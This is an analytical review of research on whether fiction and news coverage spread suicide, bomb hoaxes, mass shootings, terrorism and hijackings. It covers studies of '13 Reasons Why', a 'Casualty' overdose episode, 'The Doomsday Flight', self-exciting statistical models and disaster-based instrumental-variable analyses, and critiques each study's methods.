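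Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, based his argument on these two results and on the national trend. He argued that contagion from this story should have affected girls more than boys. Suicide among American males aged 15 to 19 had also risen by 20% between 2016 and 2017, too large a change to attribute to one television series, and he thought the original forecast had missed it. He took the same monthly figures and removed a curved trend for boys, a straight one for girls, and the correlation between neighbouring months. Boys' suicides were still unusually high in April, but they had been just as high in March, and he found no rise over the three months after the release. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April but not in March, and the April rise was not statistically significant.

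Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that Romer had reproduced their main finding, the April rise in suicides among boys. A teenage boy in the series also attempts suicide, so male viewers could identify with him, and they might have identified with the girl's distress anyway. Both of their models included a trend, and also a seasonal adjustment that Romer's lacked. They attributed the March rise to the trailers, which Netflix had aimed at young people throughout that month.

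Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that trailers would have had to do as much harm as the series itself. He cited evidence that the public had paid little attention before April. Discussion on Twitter increased only that month, and searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April. He also explained that including a trend may not be enough, because the forecasting model projects a straight line and the rise in boys' suicides was getting steeper. Suppose monthly deaths run 100, 101, 103 and 106. A straight line fitted to these figures gives 107.5 for the next month, but if the acceleration continues the figure will be 110, and the model will count 2.5 extra deaths even though no story caused them.

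This objection weakens the estimate of 195 deaths more than the evidence for an April rise, which still appeared when Romer used his own curved trend. The March rise is harder for Bridge and colleagues to explain. Treating March as a separate period, as the 2021 review did, keeps it from distorting the comparison but does not explain why suicides had already gone up. Monthly figures cannot show whether suicides fell back before the release and then rose again, but the weekly figures Romer proposed using might.

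Later research has not settled the matter. Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* and concluded that none could establish a causal relationship. In one of those studies, published in 2022, Romer attributed the rise among boys to the time of year. Hospital visits by suicidal young Americans do peak in spring. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* found that the April rate was 15% above the January rate in data from 2016 to 2021. But deaths may not follow the same pattern as hospital visits, and Bridge and colleagues had adjusted for the season, though with a smooth curve that may fit a sharp peak poorly. *Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* looked for a similar rise in Dutch youth suicides in March and April 2017 and found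 none, but a moderate rise in such a small country would be hard to tell from chance.

Studies disagree about which sex was affected more. The American study in the 2021 review used the same national death statistics as Bridge's team, but for ages 10 to 19. It estimated 66 extra deaths among males, a rise of 12%, and 37 among females, a rise of 22%. In Ontario, suicides rose about equally in both sexes, but a later study of emergency visits for self-harm found more than expected among females. A story about a girl might produce that combination, because girls attempt suicide more often than boys but die from it less often. The Ontario study of deaths found no increase in suicides by the method shown in the series, so the series probably did not raise suicides there by teaching viewers a method.

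Some viewers may also have benefited. Guinovart and colleagues describe a survey of 21,062 young people in the United States and Brazil who had watched the whole first season. Among those with a history of suicidal thoughts, 59% reported fewer such thoughts afterwards and 17% reported more. The survey left out anyone who had found the series too distressing to finish. In a study of the second season, Romer and colleagues found that vulnerable viewers who stopped partway fared worse than those who finished, though their distress might have been as much a reason for stopping as a result of it. Three of the surveys with favourable results had indirect funding from Netflix.

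### A review that found no contagion

Ferguson (2019), in *13 Reasons Why Not*, pooled population statistics and smaller studies of individuals, and concluded that the data did not support suicide contagion from fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticise him for averaging studies that were too different to combine. Some were randomised experiments and others tracked whole populations, and the outcomes ranged from deaths to symptoms of depression. The critics also say that he left out several key studies and did not assess study quality in a structured way.

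This criticism is largely right. An experiment in which a film leaves viewers no more depressed is little help in predicting whether a few people in an audience of millions will attempt suicide, and averaging it with studies of deaths can hide a real effect. But some of the critics had themselves found an effect, and the two reviews differ less than their conclusions suggest. Without the research on *13 Reasons Why*, the 2021 review would have had no sound study of deaths. Ferguson's conclusion fairly describes weak evidence, but that evidence does not show that fiction is harmless.

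### What viewers copied from a hospital drama

Most of these studies have no record of who watched what. A British team knew in advance that an episode of *Casualty*, a popular BBC hospital drama, would include a serious overdose, so they could arrange to ask patients whether they had seen it. In the episode, broadcast on 2 November 1996, a pilot in his thirties who feels guilty about a fatal crash takes the overdose. The script names the drug and stresses the damage it does.

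*Effects of a drug overdose in a television drama* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 1999) used weekly figures from 49 British hospital services for the three weeks before and after the broadcast. Cases of self-poisoning were 17% above the earlier average in the first week (7% to 28%) and 9% above it in the second (0 to 19%), then returned to normal. Deaths in England and Wales from the drug in the episode did not increase, with 34 in the three weeks before and 26 in a similar period afterwards. However, overdoses of this kind are seldom fatal, and these numbers are too small to detect a modest change.

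Viewers seem to have copied the pilot's choice of drug. Staff at 25 hospitals completed questionnaires on 1,047 patients. Among patients who watched *Casualty*, use of that drug was 106% higher after the episode than before it (interval 28% to 232%), while it changed little among patients who had not watched. A rise in the drug's popularity for some other reason should have appeared in both groups. Overdoses also increased most among people aged 25 to 34, the pilot's age group, which suggests that they identified with him. But the increase was somewhat larger among women, even though the pilot was a man.

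It is unclear whether the episode led people to take overdoses who would not otherwise have done so. Thirty-two of the patients questioned in the first week had seen it, and only about a fifth of those, six or seven people, said it had influenced their decision. Before the episode, 16 in every 100 patients were *Casualty* viewers. If 17 more patients had arrived for every 100, all of them viewers, the share would have risen to 33 of 117, or 28%. The questionnaires recorded 18%. This gap suggests that something besides watching the episode contributed to the rise, although the questionnaires covered only about half of the patients, and people who missed the episode could have heard about it.

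The time of year is one possible explanation. Simkin and Hawton's *Media Influence on Parasuicide*, a previous study by members of the same team, examined an earlier television storyline about a teenage girl's overdose. Use of the drug rose after the first broadcast, but the apparent effect disappeared when the researchers included figures from the two previous years. The 1996 study compared only six consecutive weeks, so the team could not make the same check. Other doctors questioned the 1996 study's design in published letters, *Effects of Drug Overdose in Television Drama Presentations for Self Poisoning*, and the team responded with further evidence.

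Some patients said they had avoided the drug because the episode had shown them its effects, while others said the episode had given them the idea of using it. Hawton and colleagues found no evidence that the episode had led people to poison themselves for the first time. This fits Wheeler's view that stories influence people already inclined towards the act.

### *The Doomsday Flight*

Stories about suicide show an act most viewers already know about, but the 1966 television film *The Doomsday Flight* introduced its audience to an unfamiliar crime. In the film, written by Rod Serling, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft and then demands money from the airline. The film had the second-highest ratings of the American television season.

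According to SlashFilm's *How The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Started A Bomb Threat Epidemic*, which draws on a book about Serling's series, an airline received the first bomb threat while the film was still airing. Airlines received eight threats in six days. The American pilots' union asked Serling to have the film withdrawn, and he replied that he had no control over its distribution.

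The threats resumed when the reruns aired. On 26 May 1971 a caller told the Australian airline Qantas that there was a bomb on a flight from Sydney to Hong Kong. The aircraft circled for more than five hours with 128 people aboard, according to *Qantas bomb hoax*, a page from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive. Qantas paid 500,000 dollars, but there was no bomb on the aircraft.

Newspapers of the time give good evidence that the film contributed to this crime. Refused Classification's *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*, a page on a website about Australian film censorship, reproduces several of their reports. The Canberra Times reported a witness's testimony that he and the main defendant had watched a film about an aircraft two months before the hoax, and that the defendant had remarked that it would be a good way to make money. The defendant pleaded guilty. At sentencing, the judge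 said he had apparently got the idea from the film and added cunning of his own. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that police were inclined to think he was already considering a bomb extortion when he saw the film, so it may have given him a plan more than a motive.

In August 1971 the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote to about 500 television stations in 150 cities, urging them not to show the film. The Sydney Morning Herald quoted his claim that local airlines received significantly more anonymous bomb threats each time it was shown. The agency had no power over what stations broadcast, and SlashFilm reports that only 20 agreed to stop showing it. The agency expected the distributor to remove it from the packages it sold to stations. Serling had told reporters in May that he wished he had written a stagecoach drama instead.

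A single case can show that a particular person borrowed from a particular story, and here a witness, a date and a close resemblance all support that conclusion. But one case cannot show how many threats there would have been without the film. Eight threats in six days means little without the usual weekly number for comparison. After such a broadcast, airlines and reporters are also more likely to notice and publicise threats that resemble the plot.

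The newspaper report of the agency's letter gives no figures to support the claim about reruns. Figures would have made the claim stronger evidence, because different stations showed the film on different dates, and researchers could have compared threats in cities where it had just aired with threats in cities where it had not.

Influences other than the film may have contributed to the hoaxes. In August 1970 an American airline paid 25,000 dollars to a hoaxer, and two weeks later an anonymous caller demanded 100,000 dollars from Pan American. *Airline Foils Hoaxer* (The Press, 1970) linked the second demand to the first and did not mention the film. News that an airline had paid may have encouraged hoaxers more than a drama in which the extortion plot fails. Crimes against aircraft were also already increasing. *Hijacking* (1971), a bibliography by the US Department of Transportation, dates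 the rise in hijackings to the summer of 1961, five years before the broadcast.

The threat was unusually easy to copy, because a hoaxer needed only a telephone. A quick rise in threats is therefore plausible, but the case is weak evidence of what would follow a story about something few people could do.

In August 1972 the Australian government banned another film, *Skyjacked*, after the pilots' federation cited the Qantas hoax as evidence of what such stories could inspire. The ban lasted seven months. The novel the film was based on was already on sale in Australia and had sold more than 6,000 copies. The Canberra Times described the fictional hijacker's method in detail when it reported the ban.

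## Clusters, role models and fame in mass shootings

A mass shooting takes far more preparation than a hoax call, so if publicity about one shooting leads to others, the rise in shootings may be slow and hard to detect. Apparent clusters, though, are easy to find. In January 2023, two men carried out separate mass shootings in California two days apart, and a reader asked The Trace (2023), an American news site that covers gun violence, whether contagion was getting stronger. The site found no clear evidence that the first attack had inspired the second.

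Two attacks in one week are weak evidence of contagion. Mass killings, in which at least four people die besides the killer, happen about every 12.5 days in the United States. If their timing were random, the chance of another within two days of any given killing would be 1 − exp(−2/12.5), or about 15%. Researchers therefore need a way to measure clustering beyond what chance would produce.

### How a self-exciting model works

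Seismologists use self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, to describe aftershocks. In these models each event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ·exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per day at time t, given the events before it. The baseline μ is the daily rate without any triggering. The sum runs over all earlier events, and tᵢ is the time of each one. On average, each event directly triggers α further events. The decay rate β is how fast this influence fades, and 1/β is the average delay between an event and those it directly triggers.

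Suppose α is 0.30 and the average delay is 13 days, which are roughly the published estimates for mass killings. One killing every 12.5 days is a rate of 0.080 a day. If earlier killings trigger 30% of these, the baseline is the other 70%, or 0.056 a day. Each killing initially adds αβ = 0.30/13, or 0.023 a day, which raises the rate about 40% above the baseline. The added risk falls to 37% of its initial level after 13 days and to 5% after 39 days.

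Triggered events can trigger others. With α = 0.30, one spontaneous event leads on average to 0.30 events directly, 0.09 through those, 0.027 through the next generation, and so on. Including the original, the total is 1/(1 − 0.30) = 1.43 events. Of these, 0.43 are triggered, which is again 30% of the total. The total rises steeply as α approaches 1, reaching ten events at α = 0.90.

Because the calculation uses only dates, anything that makes shootings more common for a few weeks will look like triggering unless the baseline accounts for it.

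### One list of killings, two conclusions

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to fit such a model to these crimes. They took mass killings from a list compiled by USA Today for 2006 to 2013, and other shootings from the lists of the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group.

| Events | Number | Further events triggered by each (95% interval) | Average duration in days (95% interval) |
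| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) |
| Mass killings by other means | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) |
| Shootings with at least three people shot but no more than three killed | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

The paper's summary gives the effect as "at least" 0.30 new incidents for each mass killing with firearms and at least 0.22 for each school shooting, but these are central estimates, and the true values could be well below them. An estimate of 0.30 implies that earlier killings triggered about 53 of the 176 killings, with a range from 21 to 99.

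Towers and her team let the baseline follow the long-run average and adjusted for the season and the day of the week where these mattered. This largely answers an objection that the criminologist James Alan Fox raised with The Trace, that school shootings happen only when school is in session. He also mentioned economic conditions, but most of these change slowly enough for the baseline to account for them. A disturbance that lasted only a few weeks would still look like contagion.

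The study did not measure media coverage, though it is often cited as evidence about the media. Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion in shootings with few deaths, and suggested that such shootings are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate for these shootings, 0.28, is almost the same as for mass killings, and its interval is just wide enough to reach zero. The comparison therefore does not show that heavily publicised shootings are more contagious. Attacks close together in time were also no closer geographically than others, which is what one would expect if national news spread the contagion, but also if there were no contagion.

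Lankford and Tomek studied the same killings in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* and came to the opposite conclusion. They ran 500 simulations that scattered the killings at random over the period, then compared the simulated clusters with the real ones. They also compared killings that had attracted different amounts of public attention. They found no evidence of short-term contagion in either comparison, but allowed that copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

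Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that the test was too insensitive. Lankford and Tomek had counted only how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. If killings are contagious, there should be extra ones in the first few days and a relative shortage after about a week, but by day 14 the excess and the shortage nearly cancel out. Random timing would put 69% of killings within 14 days of the last, and the contagion model would put 71% there. The real figure was 71%. With 232 killings, chance alone typically moves such a percentage by about three points, so the test was very unlikely to distinguish contagion from random timing.

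When the team compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better, scoring 260.8 against 272.3 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. They then tested both models, without refitting them, on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017. The contagion model again fitted better, scoring 313.3 against 324.9.

This is a convincing criticism of the null result but weaker evidence for contagion. In this comparison, the random model had a fixed rate while the contagion model's baseline could drift, so some of the contagion model's better fit may come from the drift. The original 2015 test is fairer in this respect because both of its models had the drifting baseline.

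Other researchers have also looked for clusters and found few. *Random Acts of Violence*, by Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson, examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and found them spread evenly over the decade. A steady long-run rate is compatible with small bursts that last a few days. But the paper also examined types of killing separately, such as family killings and public ones, and within each type the time since the last killing did not appear to help predict the next. That is harder to reconcile with contagion. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, a later study by Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), found no prominent effect for public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle one.

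### Measuring the news coverage

If publicity causes the clustering, it matters which killings get publicity. Fox (2021), in *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America*, notes that nearly half of all shootings with four or more deaths are committed by people who kill their own families, and about a fifth are committed for profit. Only 23% are public attacks with no profit motive, and these get most of the national coverage. He therefore doubts the assumption, implicit in the 2015 model, that every incident is widely reported.

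Fox and four co-authors added news coverage to the model. They tracked stories about mass shootings from 2000 to 2018 in 16 major daily newspapers, on the Associated Press newswire and on network television news. They used a self-exciting model with two kinds of event, shootings and news stories, to estimate separately how much shootings increased coverage and how much coverage increased the number of shootings. Public mass shootings had a strong effect on coverage, which in the newspapers peaked soon after an attack and faded over two weeks. Coverage had little effect on the number of public mass shootings in the short term.

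This is the most direct test of the media explanation, but it has little power to detect a small effect. From 2000 to September 2024 there were 123 public mass shootings in the United States, or one every 73 days. If their timing were random, about 21 of them, give or take four, would be followed by another within two weeks. If each attack triggered 0.05 others on average, that number would rise by at most six, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The result does count against an effect as large as 0.30 further attacks per public attack. Fox does not rule out contagion through social media, or copycats who act much later.

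### Using disasters to isolate the effect of television

The economists Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, tried a different way to test whether coverage causes later shootings. Simply comparing the two can overstate or understate the effect. For example, a period of social tension might push shootings off the news while making new ones more likely. Ideally, researchers would vary the coverage at random.

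Disasters come close to doing this. When a heatwave or wildfire kills many people somewhere in the world, a half-hour news programme has less time for shootings, and a potential attacker in America has no obvious reason to care about the disaster itself. Jetter and Walker first estimated how much disaster deaths reduced the coverage of shootings. They then used only this disaster-driven part of the coverage to predict how many shootings followed. Economists call disaster deaths, used this way, an instrumental variable. The method works only if disasters affect shootings through coverage alone.

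The data covered 1,205 evenings of ABC World News Tonight between January 2013 and June 2016. On average, shootings took up 3.7% of the programme's news time. The paper counted 912 mass shootings, defined as incidents in which at least four people were shot. An ordinary regression showed no relationship between coverage and shootings in the following week. With the instrument, each additional percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more shootings. At the average level of coverage, that is about three shootings a week (3.7 × 0.83), when a typical week had about five. The paper attributes 55% of all mass shootings in the period to news coverage. The effect appeared four to ten days after a broadcast and was gone after about twelve.

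Some checks are reassuring. Coverage did not predict shootings in the week before the broadcast, and leaving out American disasters made almost no difference. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. A typical swing in disaster deaths changed the coverage of shootings by less than half a percentage point, and the 55% comes from extrapolating that change to the full 3.7 points. Much of the variation also comes from a few extremely deadly days. Without the deadliest 1% of days, the instrument's test statistic is 8.2, below the minimum of 10 that economists usually accept.

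Other versions of the calculation gave shares from 32% upwards. In one, coverage accounted for 96% of deaths in mass shootings, which would mean that almost nobody would have died in one without ABC's reporting on shootings. In another, which used the USA Today list of mass killings, the share was 79%. Towers and colleagues had estimated that 28% of the killings on that list were triggered by earlier ones, through any channel, with an upper limit of 56%. These two well-known results in favour of contagion are hard to reconcile, even though the periods differ and reports of smaller shootings might also inspire mass killings.

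The main analysis used the Gun Violence Archive, and Fox notes that nearly half of its mass shootings involve no deaths and only 7% involve four or more. Most get no national attention, so it is unclear why their perpetrators would be responding to national news about similar crimes. When Jetter and Walker restricted the analysis to shootings with at least four deaths, the share was 51%, but the statistical evidence was much weaker.

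Jetter and Walker later revised the study. *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022) covered 2006 to 2017, counted only shootings with at least four victims killed, and used a different set of disasters: 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic episodes in countries where many Americans live. An increase of one standard deviation in shooting news, a typical day-to-day variation, raised the number of mass shootings by about 73% of a standard deviation. The effect lasted three to four weeks, compared with less than two in the earlier version. Both sets of disasters gave results in the same direction, which is a reason to take the finding seriously, but the duration of the effect seems to depend on the study's set-up.

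Walker told The Trace that the disagreement was not surprising because he and Fox had used different samples and methods. Both studies measured the amount of coverage, so they don't show whether naming the attacker or describing the attack in detail makes a difference. Jetter and Walker's only advice to journalists is therefore to report less.

### Attackers who survive

Diouane and Silver asked whether it matters if the earlier attacker survived. They divided 200 American public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 into 128 in which the attacker died at the scene and 72 in which the attacker survived. Their model has a separate α for each combination of earlier and later attack type.

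The largest estimate was that each attack with a surviving attacker led, on average, to 0.343 attacks in which the attacker died. For the 72 survivors, that comes to about 25 triggered attacks, or a fifth of the 128. The 95% interval is very wide, from 0.092 to 0.806, which corresponds to between 7 and 58 triggered attacks. Each attack in which the attacker died at the scene led to an estimated 0.139 further attacks of the same kind, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.528. The other two estimates were below 0.04.

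Even these intervals may make the evidence for contagion look stronger than it is. Diouane and Silver assumed at the outset that every α between 0 and 1 was equally likely, so an interval will always lie above zero, even if no attack ever triggered another. A lower limit of 0.013 is therefore weak evidence of contagion.

The model also fitted the attacks with a death at the scene poorly over the whole period, which suggests that their underlying rate had changed. When the researchers split the data at 2000, the estimate fell from 0.343 to 0.097 for the earlier years and 0.248 for the later ones (the paper's abstract gives 0.228). The later interval is again very wide, from 0.035 to 0.550. The average delay also fell, from 20 days to two and four days. The whole-period estimates were probably higher because a model with a constant baseline counted part of the long-term rise in shootings as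 contagion. The published baselines for the two periods also appear to be swapped. The one given for the years before 2000, 0.009 a day, would produce about 110 attacks with a death at the scene, but there were 41.

Diouane and Silver suggest that surviving attackers have more influence because investigations and trials keep them in the news. Fox found that shootings ending in an arrest received more coverage than those ending in the attacker's death, but Diouane and Silver did not measure coverage, so their explanation remains a guess. Their model also may not answer their question. They say they are studying an attacker's decision about whether to die, not the contagiousness of the attack. If news reports changed only that decision, they would affect how many attackers die but not how many attacks occur, whereas α counts additional attacks.

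### Copycats who wait for years

Copycat acts follow a very different timetable from the general contagion discussed so far. Diouane and Silver describe a 2024 study, by Lankford and a colleague, of mass shooters who had modelled themselves on an earlier shooter. The evidence for this modelling included the attackers' own statements and close similarities in background and behaviour. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years.

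A model with a 13-day decay cannot capture imitation after a long delay. After a year, the extra risk from an attack is exp(−365/13) of its starting value, which is less than a trillionth. If an imitator acts eight years later, the model counts the second attack as spontaneous.

A longer window would not help much. If every mass killing inspired 0.30 others, spread evenly over the next 16 years (an average delay of eight years), each killing would add 0.30/5,840, or about 0.00005 killings a day, to a normal rate of 0.08. That increase would be too small to detect. Yet once the pattern had continued for long enough, 30% of all killings would be imitations, counted as part of the baseline μ. A story about AI takeover that influenced a few readers over many years would likewise produce no cluster to count.

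Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, tried to avoid this limitation by letting the data determine how quickly the effect fades. Using the Brady Campaign's list, they estimated that each shooting triggered 0.90 others on average, and that 77% of those came more than two weeks later. They argue that a simple exponential decay that fits the strong effect of the first days falls too quickly to capture the later effect.

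But their results depended heavily on the list they used. With the Gun Violence Archive, they estimated that each shooting triggered 0.66 more, 90% of them within two weeks. With a much shorter list from the magazine Mother Jones, the estimate was 0.46, with 98% of the triggered shootings coming after two weeks. The lists hardly describe the same phenomenon, since the archive contains 2,669 shootings in under nine years and the magazine's full list has 118 in nearly 38. An α of 0.90 would also mean that nine in ten shootings were triggered by others.

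Boyd and Molyneux used a constant baseline rate of shootings, but 40% of the shootings they took from the magazine's list happened in the last five years it covers. Because the baseline cannot rise, the model can fit this increase only through delayed contagion. The long delays in these results may therefore be partly real and partly an effect of shootings becoming more common for other reasons.

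Jetter and Walker found that mass shootings were more likely on or after the anniversaries of the deadliest ones. They take this as support for imitation, and it fits the idea of an attacker who looks back to a role model. The finding is weak evidence about the effect of current news, because a person preoccupied with an earlier attack will know the date without news coverage.

The best evidence for copycats comes from what individual attackers wrote, said and did, and it is enough to show that role models exist. The Trace reports that the attacker in a 2012 school shooting had drawn on two earlier ones, and that the FBI warned in 2022 that the widely shared writings of another attacker could inspire imitators. That attacker had himself been influenced by earlier killers. But these cases are a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to find a role model if the attacker left writings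 behind or if the earlier crime was notorious. Notorious crimes can also serve as models for decades, which would lengthen the average gap between the original crime and the imitation. Some of these people might have attacked even without a role model.

### Fame as a motive

Some attackers have said they wanted to be famous. Jetter and Walker cite two, from 2007 and 2015, whose statements refer to becoming famous or to the attention that killers receive. *Killing the Limelight*, a thesis summarised in the journal Homeland Security Affairs, describes fame or infamy as the root of many mass shootings. Attackers' statements show that the motive exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because the record omits attackers who wrote nothing down or did not survive to be questioned.

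More ordinary pressures than the pursuit of fame may also explain these attacks. In Fox's database of public mass shooters since 1976, 83% had experienced some reported stress beforehand, most often at work. A grievance and a wish for recognition can easily go together, and a person might choose a public attack because it promises both revenge and attention. About 42% of the attackers killed themselves and police or bystanders killed another 18%, so for most of them any fame would be posthumous. Diouane and Silver speculate that this is part of the appeal, since dying brings notoriety without a trial or years of scrutiny, but they had no data on motives.

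Jetter and Walker tested the fame motive indirectly. An attacker who wanted the most attention should avoid days when the news is predictably full, such as those of the Super Bowl or the Olympics. Mass shootings were no rarer on those days, and Jetter and Walker conclude that imitation is a better explanation than fame. The test is weak because most shootings with four or more deaths are family killings or connected to other crimes, so a minority of fame-seekers could avoid the big days without visibly changing the total. Fame-seekers might also reasonably expect coverage of an attack to continue after the sporting event ends, and so see no reason to avoid those days.

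Fame could be a powerful motive for mass shootings without producing clusters. Someone who already knows that mass killers become famous learns little from one more report, so attacks need not cluster after heavy coverage. The motive would depend on a general expectation, built up over decades, that such an attack brings lasting attention. Campaigns to keep attackers' names out of the news try to weaken that expectation, but one newspaper omitting a name that the others print would hardly change it.

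## News attention as a reward for terrorism

Shooters who seek fame usually want it for themselves, whereas terrorist organisations want attention for a cause and can choose a target, place and date to attract coverage. News reports of terrorism can influence other people, as reports of suicides do, but the coverage can also be part of the purpose of the attack.

Schmid (2023), in *Prevention of (Ab-) Use of Mass Media by Terrorists (and vice versa)*, traces the strategy of using victims to reach a wider audience to anarchists of the late nineteenth century, who called it "propaganda of the deed". Schmid lists the usual goals as winning sympathy and recruits, demoralising part of the public, showing that the authorities are vulnerable, and polarising politics. Up to 800 million people saw the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics on television. A Palestinian leader later said that the unusual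 concentration of media there was one reason for the attack, and that it did not matter whether the response was positive or negative, which means that even hostile coverage rewards such a group.

Such statements show what attackers want, but not that more coverage leads to more attacks. A group might plan every attack to attract news coverage and still carry out only as many as it has the money and members for.

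### New York Times coverage and later attacks

Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, tested the link between news coverage and later attacks with the method that he and Walker also applied to mass shootings. His data on attacks came from the Global Terrorism Database, which University of Maryland researchers compile largely from news reports. Each of his 61,132 observations is a day between 1970 and 2012 on which one of 201 countries suffered at least one attack. For each observation, he counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country that day, subtracted the country's usual number, and counted the attacks there over the next seven days. On average, there were five attacks in those seven days.

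An ordinary regression showed no clear relationship once he allowed for differences between countries. The fullest version predicted fewer than one extra attack for every 20 extra articles. But, as with mass shootings, this result could hide a real effect, for instance if the police tighten security whenever a group's threats make the news.

Jetter therefore used one-day natural disasters in the United States. A storm in Tennessee, for example, leaves less space for news of an attack in Iraq. Each attacked country received about 0.36 fewer articles on disaster days and had about 0.5 fewer attacks in the following week, a ratio of 1.4 attacks per article. Attacks did not rebound over the next two months, although they should have if groups had merely postponed them.

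This calculation assumes that American disasters affect foreign attacks only through the newspaper's coverage. That is almost certainly false, because a disaster also pushes foreign news off television and out of other papers. The figure of 1.4 therefore describes the combined effect of one article and everything that rises and falls with it, so an editor who drops a single story should not expect to prevent 1.4 attacks.

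It is also unclear how much of the displaced coverage was about terrorism. On days without a disaster, an attacked country appeared in about 3.3 articles, only about 0.4 more than on a day before an attack. Most of the articles were therefore probably about something else, and disasters may have displaced those. It is also hard to see how a disaster could have displaced articles in the same day's paper during the first 26 years of the data, because the newspaper had no website until 1996 and a morning edition is printed before most of that day's events.

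The estimate is probably less precise than Jetter's margins of error suggest. It depends on 321 disasters, each of which affected every country attacked that day, but the margins allow only for similarities within a country, not between countries on the same date. *Blowing Things Up* (Jetter, 2015), an earlier draft, estimated a smaller effect of 11 to 15% more attacks per article. With an average of five attacks a week, that is 0.55 to 0.75 more attacks, about half the published figure.

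### American television and Al-Qaeda

A study of one organisation can measure coverage more exactly. Jetter (2017), in *Terrorism and the Media*, followed Al-Qaeda and its affiliates from 12 September 2001 to the end of 2015, a period with 1,849 recorded attacks. He measured the share of each day's news on five American broadcasters given to items mentioning the group, its leader or 9/11. As a measure of competing news, he used the number of people killed in natural and technological disasters worldwide.

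| Broadcaster | Extra attacks in the next week per 10 points more coverage (95% interval) | Strength of the disaster data as a predictor of coverage (10 or more is usual) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 4.4 (0.1 to 8.7) | 11.9 |
| NBC | 3.1 (0.9 to 5.3) | 10.1 |
| CBS | 2.8 (−0.2 to 5.8) | 5.7 |
| Fox News | 5.4 (1.1 to 9.7) | 13.5 |
| ABC | −1.3 (−6.2 to 3.7) | 0.5 |

By these estimates, an extra minute in a half-hour programme leads to roughly one more attack. Disasters did not predict ABC's coverage, so its row is uninformative. For the other four, average coverage would account for one to two of the 2.5 attacks in a typical week, or 40 to 80% of them. *Mediated Terrorism* (2017), a later version that added two newspapers, gave 1.2 to 2.3 attacks a week. The published version, *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (Jetter, 2019), gave 0.2 to 0.3 a day, or 1.4 to 2.1 a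 week. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because every version uses the same group's attacks and the same kind of disaster data.

It is questionable whether an armed group in Yemen or Iraq would respond within days to the American evening news. The database attributes only 49 of the attacks to Al-Qaeda without naming a regional branch, and most of the rest to affiliates fighting local wars. In the 2019 version, the effect came mainly from attacks in Iraq and from types of attack that take little planning. That makes a quick response more believable, but the finding may not apply to the group's activity elsewhere.

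The key assumption is that disasters influence Al-Qaeda only by displacing news about it, but a severe earthquake in Pakistan, where the group was active, could disrupt its operations directly. A few catastrophes also dominate the data. Judging from the paper's summary figures, a single day accounts for nearly half the variation in daily disaster deaths, so the estimates may reflect whatever else was happening around one or two dates.

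Jetter tested his method by checking whether coverage appeared to cause attacks in the three days before it, which is impossible. He found no such effect, but the check was not very sensitive. For CNN, the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the main estimate. Both of his studies are better evidence that attention can encourage attacks than of how many attacks it causes.

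### Hijackers who succeeded and hijackers who failed

Researchers can also study rewards by comparing attackers who got what they wanted with those who did not. Aircraft hijacking allows this comparison because many attempts failed. In November 1971, a hijacker in the United States escaped with $200,000 in ransom and became a folk hero. Nacos (2009), in *Revisiting the Contagion Hypothesis*, reports that he inspired more than two dozen imitators.

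*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes in detail Robert Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Holden counted an attempt as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination or escaped, and avoided immediate arrest or death. Each successful hijacking for transport, often to Cuba, led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to two, with a median delay of 44 days. Hijackers imitated successes of the same type, and Holden found no increase after failed attempts.

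Failed hijackings are a useful comparison because people heard about many of them too. If general unrest or a mere reminder of hijacking had caused the clusters, attempts should also have risen after failures. But successes may have received more coverage, and a period of lax security would make hijackings both more likely to succeed and more frequent.

Why should success matter so much? Dugan and colleagues use a simple model of choice, in which a person is more likely to commit a crime if

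p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success as the person sees it, B is the benefit and C is the cost of failure. News of a success can raise p, and news of a large ransom can raise B. News of a hijacker's arrest lowers p and makes C easier to imagine.

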